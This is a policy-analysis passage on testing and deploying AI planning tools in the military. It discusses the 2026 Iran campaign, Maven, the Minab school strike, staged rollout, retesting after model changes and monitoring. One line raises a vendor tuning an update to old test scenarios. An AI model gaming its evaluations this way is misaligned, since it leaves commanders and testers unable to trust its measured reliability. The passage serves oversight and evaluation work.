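| What evidence they need | An independent field test for major programmes, and whatever department policy requires for the rest | Risk assessments and assurance throughout the system's life | Testing within the defined use case |

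The British approach fits planning tools better, because the harm a bad plan can do depends little on the price of the software. But for the programmes it covers, the American system has the advantage of a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation who is independent of the buyers and reports to Congress. Neither JSP 936 nor the NATO principles create an equivalent official. An armed force could combine the two approaches by deciding whether a use needs a field test based on its risk, and having someone outside the buying organisation judge the result.

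Allies that buy American equipment can't assume that the United States has finished testing it. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments, no longer requires a special waiver to sell major equipment that hasn't sufficiently completed operational testing. The agencies handling these sales must instead communicate the risks. A planning tool may be too small to count as major equipment, so a foreign buyer should ask which version the Americans tested, for what use, and whether ordinary staff officers operated it.

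## Can a tool be deployed first and tested in use?

Using a planning tool in real operations can reveal faults that tests miss, but it can't replace testing, because a staff at war seldom finds out whether the tool's advice was good. The largest case so far is the US air campaign against Iran in 2026. The Pentagon has announced how many targets its forces hit with the help of AI software, but no error rate from the campaign appears to be public. A force can get many of the benefits of early use by deploying a tool in stages. The figures for the strike planner are again invented.

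### The case for deploying early

Delaying a tool for more testing can cost lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 100 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so under the old delay a crew could have flown past a missile battery before hearing about it. If testers had held the tool back for another year, crews over Iran would not have had it.

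Use in real conditions also exposes faults that don't appear in the laboratory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* gives an example from Josh Wallin, a researcher at the think tank CNAS. A DARPA dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had impressed people during the simulation.

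Long tests may also certify software that is already out of date. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven and then the Pentagon's first AI centre, said at CNAS that older command software got an upgrade every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI updates may arrive within hours or days. He said that without them the AI will become outdated and the enemy will corrupt it, until it is worse than having no AI.

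Supporters add that the existing way of planning isn't safe either. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "the most risky course of action", according to Defense One. The Decoder reports that the official US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's founding director recalls that staffs used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing them.

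### Do these arguments hold up?

Delaying a good tool or deploying a bad one can lead to more flawed plans. Suppose staffs planning by hand produce 100 plans a month, 8% of them seriously flawed. With the strike planner, the share might be 3% or 15%, and a two-month test would show which. Over those two months, deploying at once would avoid 10 flawed plans in the good case and add 14 in the bad one. If all flaws are equally harmful, immediate deployment reduces expected harm only if the good case is more than about 58% likely. If nobody measures the planner's performance after deployment, the bad case would continue to add seven flawed plans a month.

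The dogfighting program supports testing in real conditions, but it was still a test. Nobody was shooting, and an experienced pilot aboard the aircraft had the authority to take over. A commander who discovers a planning error after the missiles have landed is too late to stop the strike.

Rapid updates are a good reason to replace one long test with many short ones. Shanahan himself wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, and warned that rushing AI into the field to beat China would be risky because some systems wouldn't work as intended. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies' study for the Air Force, told Federal News Network that testing has to keep pace with retraining. Scenarios, scoring rules and trained judges account for most of the expense of a good test, and testers can reuse many of them on the next version.

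The strongest argument for deploying first is that people also make errors, so a tool only has to improve on what the force does now. Showing that it does requires measuring both the tool and current practice. In the best-known comparison, according to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large saving in staff, but it compares an exercise with a war two decades earlier.

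Speed can also multiply the errors that humans already make. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He says AI that copies current tasks can speed up this kind of error. If 1% of targets are wrong, a staff that goes from 100 targets a day to 1,000 goes from one wrong target a day to ten.

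### What a force needs in order to learn from use

Operational use produces evidence about reliability only if the force has five things:

- a record of what went into the tool, what came out, which version produced it and what the staff changed
- a way to find out what happened afterwards
- a comparison, such as similar missions that another staff planned by hand
- users who report failures without fear of punishment
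- someone with the authority to stop using the tool

Planning supply flights can meet all five. By evening, the headquarters knows which aircraft arrived, how much fuel they had left and which flights it had to replan, so it could learn a good deal from a hundred such flights.

Strike planning is much harder to learn from, partly because unused plans have no outcome. Suppose the planner offers three options for each of 100 missions, the commander picks one for each, and 90 of the chosen plans succeed. Nobody knows whether the other 200 would have succeeded. The share of all 300 options that would have worked could be anywhere from 30% to 97%. A less experienced commander choosing among the same options might do far worse than 90%.

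Errors can also stay hidden. The enemy may conceal what a strike destroyed, or lie about it, and analysts often can't visit the site. If 1% of 5,000 strikes hit the wrong kind of building and the force learned of only one in five of these errors, it would count ten and calculate an error rate of 0.2%. Even the tool's own records may be hard to collect, because military systems often work in places where, as Casterline pointed out, it isn't easy to send data to a central site.

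### How the US used Maven against Iran

Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of Project Maven, shows intelligence from many sources on one map. Palantir is its main contractor. In Iran, it was also used for planning. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Stanley as saying that the software identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including directions of attack and munitions.

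US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next. At one point, usage reached about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) in a day. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity produced.

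Accounts differ on what the language model did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting process. The difference matters because suggesting targets is much riskier than summarising reports.

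### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the school in Minab, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. The school stood on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy and had once been part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. The warnings were built into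 the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this account is right, the warnings worked but commanders bypassed them, which a test of the software alone would not have predicted.

Reports disagree about whether AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. In March, anonymous officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. The sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) took the same view. A later article, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on the AI system Maven as a contributing factor, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on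 preventing civilian harm, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. In October, people involved in the review told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, which included the school site. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Giving his own assessment the same month, David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

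An independent officer submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress whom Cohen cites. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publishing the official findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released them.

These accounts are consistent with people failing to update a record, the software passing it on as a recommendation, and other people approving it without an adequate check. They don't establish whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have read the same outdated label, but they might not have reached that building on the first day, or might have had time to look at a recent photograph. The public evidence is too limited to say that AI caused the strike or that it played no part.

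The military was also slow to learn from the error. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources said Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to supersede the third stage. Replacing the review with an investigation may be a good way to establish fault, but it left planners without the findings for months. Lewis argues that a force which doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

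### Why 13,000 targets are not 13,000 successful trials

A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said the 13,000 strikes demonstrated that these systems are useful. The strikes show that a large force can plan at this pace with AI, but they provide almost no information about how often the plans were sound.

A tally of targets struck would probably include the school hit in the Minab strike as a success, because the missiles apparently hit the building that the database listed. The tally also leaves out which recommendations officers rejected and which they should have rejected but didn't. Some sources count targets and others count strikes, though one target can take several strikes.

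It is also hard to tell how much each tool contributed. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* gives a different language model part of the credit for the strikes. If one model sorted reports, another drafted options and officers rewrote the output of both, the number of targets hit can't show whether either model was reliable.

Heavy use is no better as a measure, because a staff may send a planning tool more requests when its first answers keep needing correction. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that it is still unclear whether the work the Pentagon produces with AI is any good.

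The course of the war doesn't show whether the planner was reliable either. The head of Central Command said that US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, but by July he was reportedly warning that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A side could also lose with a perfectly reliable planner if its strategy was bad, or win despite a poor one.

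Nine days after the war began, the US deputy secretary of defence directed in a memo that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the deputy secretary as saying that this would provide stable funding. The decision may have been sound, given Maven's years of earlier use, but it can't have been based on a finished assessment of the campaign.

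### Deploying in stages

A force can start using a tool early without letting it affect strikes right away. Each stage in the table gives the strike planner more influence, and the headquarters sets the thresholds before starting.

| Stage | What the planner does | What the force learns | Threshold for the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running | Plans each night's strikes from live data, but the staff can't see the results | How often its plans are workable with real data | No serious error in 59 missions |
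| Limited use | Plans supply and training flights, and an officer checks every plan | Whether staff catch errors, and whether reporting and shutdown work | Staff catch all of 29 planted errors, and a field test of strike planning finds no serious error in 299 missions |
| Wider use | Proposes strike options in one theatre | Whether performance holds up against a real enemy | A new assessment before any new theatre or task |

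In shadow running, the tool receives the same orders and reports as the staff, at the same time and with the same gaps. Independent officers later score both sets of plans blind, so the force can compare the tool with a human baseline. If the tool makes no serious error in 59 independent missions, the force can be 95% confident that its serious-error rate is below 5%. At five missions a night, this takes 12 nights, though missions on successive nights against the same enemy will not be fully independent.

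The staff must not see the planner's output before they finish their own plan. If an officer copies the planner's route, the two plans are no longer independent, and a shared mistake will look like agreement. Shadow running can't show whether officers would rely on the planner too much, or how an enemy would respond to its plans, because nobody acts on them.

Limited use tests the people and procedures. A headquarters can discover, for example, that its log omits the version number, or that nobody on the night shift knows how to switch the planner off. Limited use won't prove that the planner plans strikes well, so the field test comes before wider use. Wallin, however, worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by treating an administrative tool like a weapon. The Pentagon could skip most of these steps for a low-risk tool.

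A gradual rollout can also provide a fair comparison with little extra work. If only six of twelve headquarters can have the planner in the first three months, the force can choose those six at random and compare their plans with those of the other six. If the most enthusiastic headquarters received it first, the comparison could not separate the effect of the planner from the effect of enthusiasm.

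A force can also move back a stage, but this becomes harder once the tool is part of the routine. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that tools that become normal risk trading human consideration for speed.

### What to retest after an update

Kane and Chaudhry call the old approach "test now, deploy forever". Retesting everything after every change would be impractical, so testers need to work out which earlier test results each change has made doubtful.

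| What changed | Which results are now doubtful | What to rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language model | Plan quality, refusals, resistance to attack, and users' sense of when to trust it | All scenarios, the red team's attacks and a short trial with staff |
| The standing instructions given to the model | Plan quality and resistance to hidden instructions | All scenarios and the attacks that use documents |
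| A data feed | Handling of units, gaps and late reports | Planted facts, traced through to the final plan |
| The screen | How many errors officers catch | Planted errors, with ordinary users |
| The theatre or the enemy's weapons | Success rates under the old conditions | New scenarios and a fresh period of shadow running |

Maven faces the most serious of these changes. CSIS reports that after a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Claude had provided Maven's language-model functions until then. Replacing Claude would leave tests of Maven's image recognition largely valid but make most results for drafting and summarising out of date. A force can't always choose when a model changes, so it should keep a set of scenarios ready for retesting.

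Testers should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compare the results case by case. Suppose each version succeeds on 95 of 100, but the new one fixes four of the old failures and fails on four scenarios that the old one handled. Officers who have learned where the planner tends to fail will now look for errors in the wrong places. Testers should also include some new scenarios, in case the vendor has tuned the update to the old ones.

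Shanahan suggested that in wartime units could do some of the testing themselves, using specially trained people who wear a patch like those of the Air Force Weapons School. Testing within the unit would suit quick reruns of stored scenarios, which can finish overnight, but it is less suitable for the final decision on an update, because a tester whose commander needs the update by morning isn't independent. A central agency could supply sealed scenarios and receive the results directly.

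### Monitoring and going back

Performance can also drift as the war changes, even if the software stays the same. A headquarters can watch whether the inputs still resemble the tested cases, how often officers and checking software reject the output, and what happens when it carries out the plans.

Suppose officers see 40 of the planner's options a night and normally reject 10% of them. If nothing has changed, they will reject ten or more about one night in 200, so ten rejections is a reasonable threshold for starting an investigation. If the share of bad options doubles and officers reject them all, they will reach that threshold about one night in four. The headquarters would probably notice within a week, but probably not on the first night.

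A fall in rejections also needs investigating, because the planner may have improved or tired officers may have stopped checking its plans. Planting a few errors each week can show which has happened.

Going back to an earlier version works only if the force has kept one that the vendor still supports and that can read the current data. The headquarters should practise switching back, and also planning by hand in case both versions fail. Switching back doesn't correct plans the faulty version has already produced, so officers also need records that let them find every such plan and recheck those that crews have not yet flown.

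### When is urgent deployment defensible?

Deploying a tool on incomplete evidence is easiest to defend when waiting would do clear harm, the tool's errors would do little harm, and the old method remains available. The threat warnings sent to aircrews may meet these conditions. A false warning usually causes only a detour. A missed threat leaves the crew no worse off than they were without the tool, as long as they still get the older reports and don't assume they are safe when no warning comes.

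Deploying an untested strike planner is harder to justify, because a mistaken strike can't be undone. It might still be justified if an attack had killed or cut off most of the planning staff and the realistic alternative was no plan. Even then, the commander should limit the tool to targets that officers can verify from separate, recent evidence, and set an end date for its use. Urgency doesn't remove the duty to verify targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism would apply whether a person or a program had proposed the target.

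To accept the risk of using a planner sensibly, commanders need to know which version they have, what it was tested on, how many serious errors it made, which conditions nobody has tested, and who can switch it off. A notice for the strike planner might read: "Version 6 made two serious errors in 40 desert missions, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 17%. Nobody has tested it over cities or with jammed data. Check every building against imagery less than a month old. This permission ends in 14 days." A commander can read this in under a minute, and it is far more useful than a report that the planner did well in a demonstration.
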